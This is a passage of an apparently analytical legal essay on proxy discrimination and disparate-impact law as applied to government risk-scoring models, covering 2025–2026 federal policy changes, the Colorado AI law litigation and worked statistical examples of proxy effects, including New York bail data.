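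Hardiman agreed that a challenger must show both purpose and effect, but he measured the effect partly by comparing the schools before and after the change. According to Ogletree, a law firm that advises employers, this deepens the disagreement among the appeals courts and may lead to Supreme Court review. Fagan considers it unsettled whether neutral criteria may be used to pursue diversity, and cites an article by Sonja Starr, who has criticized the use of sex in sentencing scores, for the view that this is lawful.

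### The Justice Department's memorandum on proxies

The Trump administration has sided with Alito. On July 29, 2025, the Attorney General sent federal agencies the Justice Department's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025), which has a section on "unlawful proxies." The section covers funding recipients that intentionally use neutral criteria as substitutes for race, sex or another protected characteristic. Criteria become suspect if a recipient selects them because they "correlate with, replicate, or are used as substitutes for" such a characteristic, or adopts them to help or hurt a group.

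One of the memorandum's examples is an organization that aims its recruitment at areas "chosen primarily because of their racial or ethnic composition rather than other legitimate factors." The memorandum also warns against scholarships for "underserved geographic areas" if the sponsor's goal is to enroll more people of a certain race.

This is mostly the *Arlington Heights* test in an administrator's words, but the phrase about correlation could cause problems for risk models. Software that selects predictors keeps zip code because it predicts the outcome, and part of that predictive power may come from race. Someone could call this selecting a variable "because" it correlates with race. The requirement of intentional use supports the opposite reading, under which the 0.10 in the county weight is not an unlawful proxy because nobody intended it.

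The memorandum's best practices are nonbinding. The department suggests that recipients document legitimate reasons for any criterion that might correlate with a protected characteristic, and that they check neutral criteria for proxy effects before adopting them. Keeping such a record is sensible under any version of the law. But on the same page the department warns that "intent to influence demographic representation" is legally risky, so a record showing that an agency found a proxy effect and replaced the variable to reduce it is the kind of evidence a challenger would look for.

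The department has since applied the theory to university admissions. The closest case to a risk score is the Davis Scale, which the medical school of the University of California, Davis, uses to rate applicants on eight facts about disadvantage, such as family income, parents' education and whether the applicant grew up in an area short of medical care. The scale does not use race, and admissions staff consider it alongside grades and test scores. The Justice Department's civil rights division called the scale a proxy for race in a June letter to the school, *United States' Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026).

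Its evidence included the school's own statistics. Of applicants from underrepresented groups, 27.8% had grown up in an underserved area, compared with 10.4% of other applicants. The school had also simulated admitting the top 5% of its applicants. Underrepresented groups, who were 22% of applicants, received 10.7% of the places based on grades and test scores alone, 15.3% after an adjustment for disadvantage, and 22.7% after a double adjustment. A slide described this as "proof of concept" for a race-blind method.

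These numbers show correlation, which would not be enough on its own. The letter relies more on a remark by the admissions dean, Mark Henderson, who told a reporter that class overlaps hugely with race and "that's how we skirted the issue." Without that remark the school would have a decent defense, because it could say that it chose students who had known hardship because it wanted such doctors, and that the racial result pleased it but was not its motive. The school rejects the finding, according to California Insider's *DOJ Says UC Davis Medical School Used Race-Based Admissions*. The finding is an accusation and not a ruling, and the Justice Department said it would sue if negotiations failed.

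The Justice Department's *United States' April 18, 2025 Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), an August letter to Duke University's law school, applies the idea to whether applicants were the first in their family to attend college or had received federal grants for low-income students. The department conceded that Duke's published policy keeps racial data from reviewers, but it cited emails in which administrators hoped new criteria would help "our diversity goals." The letter cites the Harvard decision, not the memorandum, but uses the same reasoning. In both letters the disputed criteria helped Black and Hispanic applicants. The memorandum's wording would also cover a police department that picked zip codes to stop more Black drivers.

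No court appears to have ruled on the memorandum itself. Judges have blocked related policies, mostly because of how the government made or worded them. In February 2025 the Education Department told schools that using non-racial information as a proxy for race was illegal. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland struck down that guidance in August 2025 in *American Federation of Teachers v. Department of Education* (2025). New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that Judge Stephanie Gallagher found the department had violated the law by threatening schools' federal funding. She took no position on whether the policy was a good one.

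Grant conditions may matter more to state agencies. Since 2025 the administration has required recipients to certify that they run no diversity programs that violate civil rights law, and a recipient that certifies falsely can owe three times the government's loss. In March 2026 Judge Matthew Kennelly blocked the requirement for an anti-trafficking charity, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment (*Freedom Network USA v. Trump*, 2026). At a hearing that month, the government acknowledged that it had not defined "illegal DEI," although it had issued the memorandum listing examples seven months earlier.

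### Laws that name zip codes

Some legislators have restricted zip codes explicitly instead of relying on a general test of intent. Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using zip codes "as a proxy for protected classes" when they recruit, hire, promote, discipline or dismiss people. The same amendment bars employers from using artificial intelligence that has a discriminatory effect. The act covers the state, its cities and its other governmental units, whatever their size, but only as employers. A parole board or unemployment office in Illinois could still use zip codes to score the public, subject to the Constitution and federal statutes.

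The amendment does not define "proxy." Suppose a city finds that employees with long commutes quit sooner and so scores applicants by zip code. The city has done nothing wrong if a proxy is a variable someone uses to take race into account, but it probably has if a proxy is any variable that carries information about race. The city could avoid the argument by scoring travel time directly, though travel time may correlate with race too.

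California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with" a protected one. An employer's reasons do not affect whether a variable is a proxy, but using one is unlawful only if it results in discrimination. The regulations apply to state and local government employers as well as private ones. By contrast, the Labor Department's 1994 letter on unemployment profiling bars ten personal traits but no measure of location, so Washington State can use county in its model.

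### What "proxy discrimination" means

Scholars, like lawmakers, disagree about what "proxy discrimination" means. Michael Tschantz's *What Is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys the competing definitions, some of which depend on statistical association, some on cause and effect, and some on a person's intentions. The constitutional test depends on intent, while California's definition depends on statistical association.

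Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed a narrower statistical definition in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). They call a neutral variable a proxy if its usefulness comes at least partly from its correlation with a protected characteristic, regardless of intent. They worry that a program denied a predictive trait will find substitutes for it without being told to. On this definition, county is a proxy in the invented unemployment model because 0.10 of its 0.30 comes from race. If the whole 0.30 reflected scarce jobs, county would not be a proxy, even if it tracked race just as closely.

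Fagan measures the same thing and calls it proxy power. He imagines a bank that predicts loan defaults from two facts, whether a person has changed their last name and how many joint accounts they hold. Each fact explains half of the variation in defaults. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, the share each fact explains drops to zero, because the two facts had predicted default only by revealing who was divorced.

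Fagan would let agencies keep some of these variables. If two models predict equally well, he thinks the agency should use the one with less total proxy power. Under this test, an unemployment office would have to replace county with the local unemployment rate if it could do so without losing accuracy. Where dropping a proxy would make predictions slightly less accurate, he suggests that lawmakers cap proxy power and refine the caps as courts and designers learn more. The person suing would have to find the better model, as long as they can get the data to test one.

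Fagan presents this test as a way to decide whether a tool is narrowly tailored, but under the Constitution a court reaches that question only after it has found a racial classification or a racial purpose, and most risk scores have neither. The test would fit better in a statute like the Illinois one, which needs a definition of a proxy. The test also requires data on race, which state unemployment offices already collect for civil rights reviews. But under the 2025 memorandum, an office that dropped county from its model after seeing the racial comparison might have to explain why it ran the comparison.

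## Rules about unequal effects, and their withdrawal

Someone who cannot show why an agency chose a predictor may still be able to challenge its effects. Some civil rights laws include rules against disparate impact, which apply regardless of motive. Since April 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing these rules wherever it can do so without an act of Congress.

### The three steps

Title VII contains the most detailed version of the test, so a hiring score is the easiest example. Suppose a city predicts which applicants for bus-driving jobs would quit within two years, and interviews those with the lowest risk. The predictors are driving experience, the number of jobs held in the past five years, and zip code, which the city uses as a rough measure of commuting time. The city interviews 200 of its 400 white applicants and 60 of its 200 Black applicants.

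A rejected Black applicant who sues must first prove that a particular practice, here the score, caused this gap. Showing that the city employs few Black drivers would not be enough, because that could have many causes, including who applied. With a simple formula, an analyst can remove zip code, rerun the model and see how much the gap shrinks. If nobody can separate the elements of a selection process, Title VII lets the applicant challenge the whole process, which may matter for complex machine-learning models.

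The city must then prove that the score is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." It would use its records of drivers hired before it had the score. If 20% of those the model would have chosen quit within two years, compared with 35% of the rest, the city would probably succeed, because training a driver is expensive. It would have more trouble if it had bought a score that a vendor built for office clerks.

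The applicant can still win by showing that the city refuses to adopt another practice that works as well and has a smaller racial gap. Here the applicant's expert refits the model without zip code:

| | The city's score | The score without zip code |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants interviewed | 200 of 400 (50%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Black applicants interviewed | 60 of 200 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
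| Past drivers the model would have chosen who quit | 20% | 20% |

If the city keeps zip code after seeing these results, it loses the case. This last step is harder to pass with a model than it was with older hiring rules. An employer that required a diploma had few obvious substitutes, but an analyst can fit hundreds of versions of a model in an afternoon, and several may predict about equally well while choosing different people. The city therefore has a reason to look for the version with the smallest gap before an applicant's expert finds it.

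The test is harder to apply when the groups' base rates differ. Banks and colleagues point out that even a highly accurate model will then produce gaps that no alternative can completely remove. Closing one gap may also open another, as the carpenters' test scores showed, and the case law gives judges little help in deciding which gap matters more.

### Where the test comes from

The Supreme Court created the test in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white workers, and neither had much to do with how well people did the work. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the justices held that none was required, because Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation."

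In 1989 the Court made these claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the better-paid staff were white. The justices held that workers must identify the specific practice behind such a gap and disprove the employer's justification. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress kept the first requirement but put the burden of proving necessity back on employers. It also wrote the three steps into Title VII.

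The Fair Housing Act contains no such steps. *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) concerned where a state agency had placed tax credits for low-income housing. The Court nonetheless held that the act covers unequal effects, because it forbids a landlord or agency to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and those words describe a result. It also held that a plaintiff must trace the gap to a policy, since a statistical difference alone is not enough, and that housing authorities must have leeway to explain their reasons.

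Rules against unequal effects had a weaker legal basis under Title VI, which covers most state agencies. The statute's text forbids only intentional discrimination, but from 1964 federal departments issued regulations that also covered unequal effects. The Justice Department's version barred funding recipients from using "criteria or methods of administration which have the effect" of discriminating by race, color or national origin. A risk score is a criterion, so the rule applied to scores used by state prisons, courts and police departments that took Justice Department money.

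People harmed by a score soon lost the ability to enforce that rule in court. Martha Sandoval sued Alabama under the regulations because it gave its driving test only in English, which excluded people from other countries. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court ruled against her, five to four. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that people can sue under Title VI only over what the statute itself prohibits, and that the regulations prohibited conduct the statute allows. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid. After that, a prisoner who objected to a score's unequal effects could complain to the Justice Department, but only federal officials could act on the complaint.

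### The Title VI rules

On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to end liability for disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible." The order told agencies to give such cases low priority, withdrew the 1966 and 1973 presidential approvals of the Justice Department's Title VI rules, and directed the Attorney General to start repealing every agency's equivalent rules.

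The Department of Justice (2025) repealed its own rules on December 10, effective immediately. It deleted the ban on criteria with a discriminatory effect, a similar ban covering where funding recipients place their facilities, a rule on hiring, and a provision that allowed and sometimes required recipients to use race to overcome unequal effects. The department announced that it would no longer pursue recipients for disparate impact.

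The department's statutory argument is strong. Title VI allows agencies only to "effectuate" the ban on discrimination, and a rule against conduct that the ban permits does not do that. Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so a future administration that restored the rules would have to persuade judges that its reading was the best one. Defenders of the rules can reply that a ban on unequal effects catches hidden discrimination that nobody can prove, and that Congress left the rules in place for decades. The department answered that the rules were too broad to count as a safeguard against hidden discrimination.

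The Department of Transportation made the same change in 2026 for the transit systems, highway departments and other bodies it funds. Each department has its own Title VI regulations, so neither repeal changed the conditions on federal money that states receive from other departments. State unemployment offices answer mainly to the Labor Department, which instructed them in a 1994 letter, still in effect, to avoid discriminatory results. Because of the executive order, federal officials are unlikely to enforce that instruction.

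The Department of Housing and Urban Development, the main regulator in housing, proposed leaving the interpretation of disparate impact to the courts instead of reinterpreting the law, according to *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind*, a note by the law firm Baker Donelson. The department reasoned that judges would no longer defer to its views anyway. The firm found this puzzling, since courts may still take an agency's expertise into account. The proposal could not affect the Supreme Court's ruling in *Inclusive Communities*, so tenants and applicants can still sue.

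### Credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a protected characteristic, and has no phrase like "otherwise make unavailable." Regulators had read the Act to cover unequal effects since 1977, relying on what members of Congress wrote when they amended it.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, rejected that reading on June 12, 2026, in response to a question from the Federal Trade Commission. *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) compares the act with the three statutes that the Supreme Court has read to cover effects even though they don't expressly provide for this. It finds that all three contain wording about results, while the credit act does not. In 2018 the office had told the Consumer Financial Protection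 Bureau that the broader reading was reasonable. The new opinion explains the change by noting that the 2018 question was only whether the reading was permissible, not whether it was the best one.

Some lower courts have accepted disparate impact claims under the credit act, though often without examining its text, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question. The office has the stronger textual argument. Under its opinion, a lender still discriminates intentionally if it picks a neutral trait because it expects the trait to track race. The opinion's example is an employer that singles out workers with a certain pension status on the assumption that they are older.

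Other regulators reached the same result. The bureau removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation, effective July 21, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), which cautions that courts may not agree with the change. The FTC declared that it had exceeded its powers whenever it brought disparate impact claims.

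### The Title VII opinion

Title VII posed a harder problem for the administration, because Congress had written the disparate-impact test into the statute. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), asked the Office of Legal Counsel in February 2026 whether the test was constitutional as her agency applied it. T. Elliot Gaiser, who heads the office, answered on June 9 that it was not. The office's opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), reads the statute narrowly to avoid concluding that it is void.

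Gaiser argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so an employer who can be liable for such effects has to study its results by race. If it finds a gap, it can defend the practice in an expensive lawsuit or change it for a racial reason. Gaiser considers such a change intentional discrimination, even if the new practice is neutral on its face, and holds that the government may not push employers into doing what the Constitution forbids it to do itself. His main example was New Haven's decision to discard a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did best, which the Supreme Court held unlawful in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Scalia wrote in that case that Title VII's effects rules "place a racial thumb on the scales."

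Gaiser therefore treats disparate impact as a way of detecting likely intent, and he changes each step to match. In the bus-driver case, the city would no longer have to prove that its score predicts quitting. He presumes that selection procedures are job related and asks only that a practice be "rational, convenient, or helpful." The applicant would have to prove that the score, not some outside cause, produced the gap, and that the alternative was equally effective and no more costly. If the score without zip code raised the expected share of quitters from 20% to 21%, or if experts reasonably disagreed about that figure, the city would win.

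He also attacked the government's 1978 guidelines on hiring tests, under which an employer whose test has unequal effects should show with a formal study that the test is valid. He counted 34 items of documentation that the guidelines list as essential for a study of whether scores predict performance. A small employer could fairly call that excessive, but analysts in a city that has already fitted a statistical model should have done much of this work anyway, such as defining the outcome and reporting the average and spread of the scores.

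The weakest part of the opinion is its treatment of the 1991 act. Congress passed the act because it thought *Wards Cove* was too generous to employers, yet Gaiser asks less of employers than even *Wards Cove* did, which required a practice to serve the employer's goals "in a significant way." For alternative practices, Congress told courts to apply the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. Gaiser nevertheless relied on *Wards Cove* for the requirement that an alternative be no more costly. That wording first appeared in a 1988 opinion, but only four justices joined it. He also suggested that *Griggs* was about probable intent, since Duke Power had introduced its written test on the day Title VII took effect. But the justices wrote in *Griggs* that a lack of discriminatory intent does not excuse a practice.

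His best support is *Callais*. He thinks Title VII should be narrowed toward intent as the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act.

### Is attention to effects a racial classification?

Gaiser's critics argue that an employer can look at results by race without sorting anyone by race. Banks and colleagues distinguish between a model that produces unequal results, a model that does so through proxies, and a person who notices the inequality and picks a different model to reduce it. Only the last involves anyone thinking about race. They cite the law professor Pauline Kim, who argues that even this involves no racial classification, so strict scrutiny should not apply. Justice Anthony Kennedy similarly wrote in *Inclusive Communities* that "mere awareness of race" does not doom a housing authority's plan that uses race-neutral tools.

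The two sides can agree on every fact in the bus-driver case. The score without zip code does not use race, and it gives a white and a Black applicant with the same record the same result. But 20 white applicants lose an interview because the city switched to it, and the city switched because of the racial gap. Kim would look at how the formula treats each applicant, while Gaiser looks at why the city chose it. He holds that a racial motive makes even a neutral change discriminatory, citing a general statement in *Callais* and Justice Samuel Alito's nonbinding dissent from the refusal to hear the Fairfax County school case.

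His position also has a difficulty. He accepts that refusing an alternative that costs nothing and works equally well is evidence of discrimination, so the city may be liable if it refuses to drop zip code. But on his account, the city discriminates against white applicants if it drops zip code in order to interview more Black applicants. He did not explain how the city could avoid both problems. Its safest course would be to have another reason for the switch, such as a preference for shorter formulas, but it would be odd for the law to reward that.

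### Whom the opinion binds

The opinion "binds only the EEOC", which asked for it, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) adds that the opinion cannot change the law on disparate impact. Judges can ignore the opinion, but they must still follow *Griggs* and the 1991 act.

Public employers probably face less risk of federal enforcement than that suggests. The Justice Department, not the EEOC, files Title VII suits against state and local governments, and it is unlikely to reject its own lawyers' advice. Both agencies had already dropped disparate impact cases after the 2025 order, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Lawyers and economists told the outlet that employers should keep testing for unequal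 effects because workers can still sue and states can still enforce their own laws. One adviser, Stefanie Camfield, said many disputes over decisions made now will not reach a court until after Trump has left office. Labor economists reported that fewer new clients had asked for broad audits in recent years, partly because ending them saves money.

The opinion does not cover age. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims by older workers in 2005, and Gaiser left them out because age, unlike race, is not a suspect classification under the Constitution. If the city's score screened out older drivers, the opinion would not change the city's legal position.

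### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

The administration also used the argument about pressure to use race against a state law, Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205. Passed in 2024, it was the broadest state law on artificial intelligence at the time. It required companies that build or use AI systems for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination," which included unintended unequal effects. The state's own attorney general, Phil Weiser, called the bill "really problematic," according to the complaint that xAI (2026), the maker of the chatbot Grok, filed on April 9, 2026.

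xAI argued that the law was too vague, burdened trade between states and violated the Equal Protection Clause, among other claims. On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case, the first time it had done so against a state AI law, and the court agreed. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out two objections. The department claimed that making companies prevent unintended effects forces them to discriminate, which is Gaiser's argument in another setting. It also objected that the law exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

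The objection to the exemption is narrower and more persuasive, because in the exemption the legislature itself allowed discrimination for some purposes. A state could fix that defect by deleting a sentence. The first objection, if it succeeded, would endanger every law against unequal effects, including the provisions that Congress wrote into Title VII.

No judge ruled on either objection before the legislature amended the law in May. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that on April 27 a magistrate judge paused enforcement until two weeks after a decision on xAI's request for an injunction. All parties had asked for the pause, partly because the legislature was likely to change the law. The new act removed the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC,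 a privacy group.

Starting January 1, 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces that duty with rights to information. A company must tell people that it uses an automated system in an important decision. If the result is unfavorable, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review where this is commercially reasonable. Someone rejected because of a score could fix an error in an employment record, but could not demand a model with a smaller racial gap. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

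The new act covers decisions about "essential government services and public benefits," but its duties apply to any "person doing business in Colorado." That phrase fits the vendor of a benefits score better than the state office that uses the score.

Weiser's office published draft rules in August 2026 and took comments until October 26. The new act makes many of xAI's claims moot, in the view of the National Law Review (2026), but the suit was still pending in early October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The pause on enforcement also covers the new act, according to LawFuel (2026). In July, a federal proposal against state AI laws still cited the Colorado law that the legislature had repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

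### What remains for a state or local agency

| Score | Federal rule on unequal effects | Who is likely to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| A city's hiring score | Title VII | Applicants and workers |
| A housing authority's score for tenants | Fair Housing Act | Applicants and tenants |
| A state lender's credit score | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, if courts reject the new federal reading | Loan applicants |
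| A state unemployment office's score | The Labor Department's 1994 letter | The Labor Department, in principle |
| A state parole board's score | None from the Justice Department since December 2025 | Nobody, unless another federal funder has its own rule |

The agencies with the most power over people now have the least federal incentive to look for a model with less unequal effects. A parole board can compare ten versions of its recidivism tool and choose the most accurate, even if the second most accurate is nearly as good and has half the racial gap. Unless someone can prove a racial purpose, the board has probably broken no federal rule. Before December 2025, a board that did this risked an inquiry by the department that funded it.

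By contrast, a rejected applicant can still sue the same state's personnel office under Title VII, using an expert and an alternative model. State law may add to the office's legal risk, as the employment rules in Illinois and California do, but those rules do not cover a parole board's decisions about prisoners. Someone who wants a parole board to consider unequal effects will usually have to persuade the board's own officials or the state legislature.

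## What a model does when race is left out

Almost every public agency that builds a risk model leaves race out of it. The weights on variables that correlate with race then change, because they include part of race's predictive power. In the invented unemployment model, this proxy effect accounted for 0.10 of the 0.30 weight on county. An agency with race data can calculate and remove the proxy effect, but only by using race when it fits the model.

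### How a weight absorbs race

Suppose that a person's risk depends on one recorded fact, X, and on membership in a group, G:

risk = a + bX + cG

Let X be 1 for people in zip code 1 and 0 for people in zip code 2. Let G be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B. Then b is the difference that zip code makes between two people in the same group, and c is the difference that group makes between two people in the same zip code.

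If the groups live in different places, X also predicts G:

G = g + dX

Here g is group A's share of the residents of zip 2, and d is how much larger its share is in zip 1. Individuals vary around this line, but the variation averages out. An analyst without a column for G can fit risk only to X, which amounts to putting the second equation into the first:

risk = (a + cg) + (b + cd)X

The weight on X is now b + cd instead of b, and the extra cd is the proxy effect. It disappears if either c or d is zero. A zip code can be almost entirely Black and have no proxy effect if its Black and white residents have the same risk. People arguing about zip codes often mention only d, the correlation with race.

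The formula is exact for models that add up points, as most criminal justice tools do. It is approximate for logistic regression, which most states use for unemployment claims, but the weights usually shift in the same direction.

For an example, take 500 people in each group. In zip 1 there are 400 from group A and 100 from group B, and in zip 2 the numbers are reversed. Everyone starts with a risk of 0.10. Living in zip 1 adds 0.10, and belonging to group A adds 0.20. Group A makes up 80% of zip 1 and 20% of zip 2, so d is 0.60, and a race-blind model gives zip 1 a weight of

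0.10 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.22

The weight more than doubles and the constant rises from 0.10 to 0.14, so the model scores everyone in zip 1 at 0.36 and everyone in zip 2 at 0.14.

Those scores are correct for each zip code as a whole. In zip 1, the outcome occurs for 160 of the 400 people in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B, or 36% of all 500. Within each zip code, the errors are largest for the smaller group. The 100 members of group B in zip 1 have a risk of 0.20 but a score of 0.36, and the 100 members of group A in zip 2 have a risk of 0.30 but a score of 0.14. For everyone else, the score is off by only 0.04.

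### Fitting with race and scoring without it

To remove the proxy effect, the agency can first fit the model with G included, which recovers the true weights of 0.10 for zip 1 and 0.20 for group A. It then scores everyone as if they had the average value of G, which is 0.5 here because half the people belong to group A. This adds 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 to every score. People in zip 1 now score 0.30 and people in zip 2 score 0.20.

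A stricter agency might drop zip code as well. It would then have no predictors left and would have to give everyone the overall average, 0.25.

| | A, zip 1 | B, zip 1 | A, zip 2 | B, zip 2 | Gap between groups' average scores | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk, and the score if race is a predictor | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Race left out | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.132 | 0.064 |
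| Fitted with race, scored at the average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Race and zip code left out | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.13 |

All three models that score people without using their race under-score group A and over-score group B on average. The two-step method does so by 0.10 for each person. Dropping zip code causes the largest errors for the people at the extremes, under-scoring group A in zip 1 by 0.15 and over-scoring group B in zip 2 by the same amount.

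Each row narrows the gap between the groups and makes the scores less accurate. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the 0.20 for group A represents. If police arrest members of group A more readily for the same conduct, the "actual" risk is inflated, and a lower score may be closer to the truth. If employers turn away members of group A, those members do stay unemployed longer, and a lower score makes the state less likely to offer them help.

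With a single predictor, the two-step method changes people's scores but not their order, since zip 1 still comes first. A fixed cut-off of 0.35 would flag all of zip 1 under the race-blind model and nobody under the two-step method. A state that fills 500 places from the top of its list would pick the same 500 people under either method.

The order changes once a model has several predictors with different proxy effects. Suppose that having worked in a shrinking industry adds 0.15 to anyone's risk and is equally common in both groups and both zip codes. Its weight stays at 0.15 whether or not the model includes race. Compare a claimant from zip 1 whose industry is healthy with one from zip 2 whose industry is shrinking:

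| | Zip 1, healthy industry | Zip 2, shrinking industry |
|---|---|---|
| Race left out | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Fitted with race, scored at the average | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The two-step method ranks the claimant from zip 2 above the other claimant, even though 29% of people like the zip 2 claimant will exhaust their benefits, against 36% of people like the other. The office will therefore reach somewhat fewer of the people who will exhaust their benefits. It will also select fewer people from group A. Advocates for group A would probably welcome that if the score decided who stays in jail, but might object if it decided who gets help finding work.

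### Pope and Sydnor's method for unemployment claims

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, set out the two-step method and tested it on data from the unemployment profiling system. They wanted a compromise on predictors such as zip codes and credit scores, which are informative but also correlate with traits the law puts off limits. They found that their method eliminates proxy effects and is more accurate than dropping the disputed predictors. The two-step method is also more accurate in the worked example, with an average error of 0.10, compared with 0.13 for dropping zip code.

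They sorted predictors into the socially acceptable, the socially unacceptable and the contentious. Other researchers have criticized that sorting because many predictors that look acceptable, such as a criminal record, also correlate strongly with race. The formula also suggests that whether a variable discriminates depends on the rest of the model. The same zip code has a weight of 0.10 in one model and 0.22 in another, and the only difference is whether the analyst had race in the data. The New Jersey Administrative Code, however, requires the state to build its profiling model from "nondiscriminatory variables," which treats discrimination as a property of the variable.

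Unemployment offices could use the method more easily than most agencies because they already collect claimants' race for civil rights reviews. But the Labor Department bans the use of race in profiling systems, so a state would have to argue that a model fitted with race does not use race if no claimant's own race affects their score.

Most of the later papers that cite *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* concern insurance prices or loans, not public agencies. In 2020, federal credit rules generally barred lenders from asking an applicant's race, and without that information nobody can measure c or d.

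### Bail decisions in New York City

*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) is the fullest test on criminal justice data. It reviews eight widely used tools for policing, bail, sentencing and parole, and finds that none took race as an input. Six left out education, employment or both, but all eight used some measure of past crime. Virginia's sentencing commission found that race strongly predicted reoffending, but excluded it because it was "standing in" for things like poor schools and limited jobs. The commission admitted that this made its predictions somewhat less accurate. The federal parole commission dropped employment and education from its score because they were heavily correlated with race, but kept prior convictions.

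Some developers, including those of a tool that predicts violence by psychiatric patients, have reported that their models were only trivially less accurate without race. This may be because race adds little once the other predictors are known, in which case c and the proxy effects are small. Or the other predictors may reveal race so well that the model hardly needs it as an input. An agency can tell which it is by fitting the model with and without race and comparing the weights on the other predictors.

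Yang and Dobbie did this with court records from New York City. They started with all 1.46 million arraignments between November 2008 and November 2013 and kept those of Black and white men whose cases continued past the first hearing and who were released before trial. That left 264,379 cases, about three-quarters of them with Black defendants. The outcome was failure to appear in court, the only risk that New York judges could lawfully consider when they set bail. Of the Black defendants, 16% missed a court date, compared with 10% of the white defendants.

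The predictors resembled those of the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool that at least forty jurisdictions had adopted. They included age, the current charge, past convictions, past failures to appear and the average income of the county of arrest. All of them correlated with race. Compared with white defendants, Black defendants were on average three years younger and had more prior misdemeanor convictions (2.3 versus 1.1).

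With race in the model, a Black defendant was 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than a white defendant with the same record. When Yang and Dobbie removed race, the other weights moved as the formula predicts:

| Predictor | Weight with race in the model | Weight with race left out |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of age | −2.6 points | −2.8 points |
| Charge of driving under the influence | −6.4 | −7.2 |
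| Property charge | −1.3 | −1.5 |
| One more prior failure to appear | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| $10,000 more in county income | +0.5 | +0.4 |

The drunk-driving charge shows that a proxy effect can lower a defendant's predicted risk. The charge accounted for 12% of white defendants' cases but 4% of Black defendants' cases, so in a race-blind model it partly stands in for being white and lowers predicted risk more than it would if race were included. Dividing −0.8 by 3.5 gives a d of about −0.23, so a man facing this charge was roughly 23 percentage points less likely to be Black than a similar man whose charge fell into the study's leftover category.

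These are small changes. Yang and Dobbie describe the proxy effects in common tools as substantial, but the weight on prior failures to appear, one of the most useful predictors, hardly changed. Their simulations, in which the city releases the 50% or 70% of defendants with the lowest scores, also show modest effects on who would go free.

| Model | Black share of those released, at 50% | Black share, at 70% | Missed court, at 50% | Missed court, at 70% |
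|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race as a predictor | 63.61% | 69.01% | 8.35% | 10.13% |
| Race left out | 69.49% | 71.83% | 8.38% | 10.20% |
| Fitted with race, scored at the average | 70.40% | 72.20% | 8.40% | 10.23% |
| Fitted on white defendants only | 70.29% | 71.75% | 8.42% | 10.29% |

At the 50% level, removing race as a predictor raises the Black share of those released by almost six percentage points, and removing the proxy effects adds less than one more. Most of the increase in this data therefore comes from removing race itself, though the article gives a different impression. Missed court dates rise only slightly in every case.

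Yang and Dobbie estimate that the two-step method would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years than the race-blind model. They appear to have applied the gain of 0.92 points to all 379,048 cases with a bail hearing. Since the simulation releases only half of those, the figure is probably nearer 1,700. The total number released is fixed, so each additional Black defendant released means one fewer white defendant released.

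The two professors acknowledge another limit in the data. Nobody can know whether a detained defendant would have come to court, so the models are trained only on the roughly 85% of defendants who were released before trial. If judges used information missing from the records, and used it differently for Black and white defendants, the 3.5-point estimate may be too high or too low.

### Fitting the model on white defendants only

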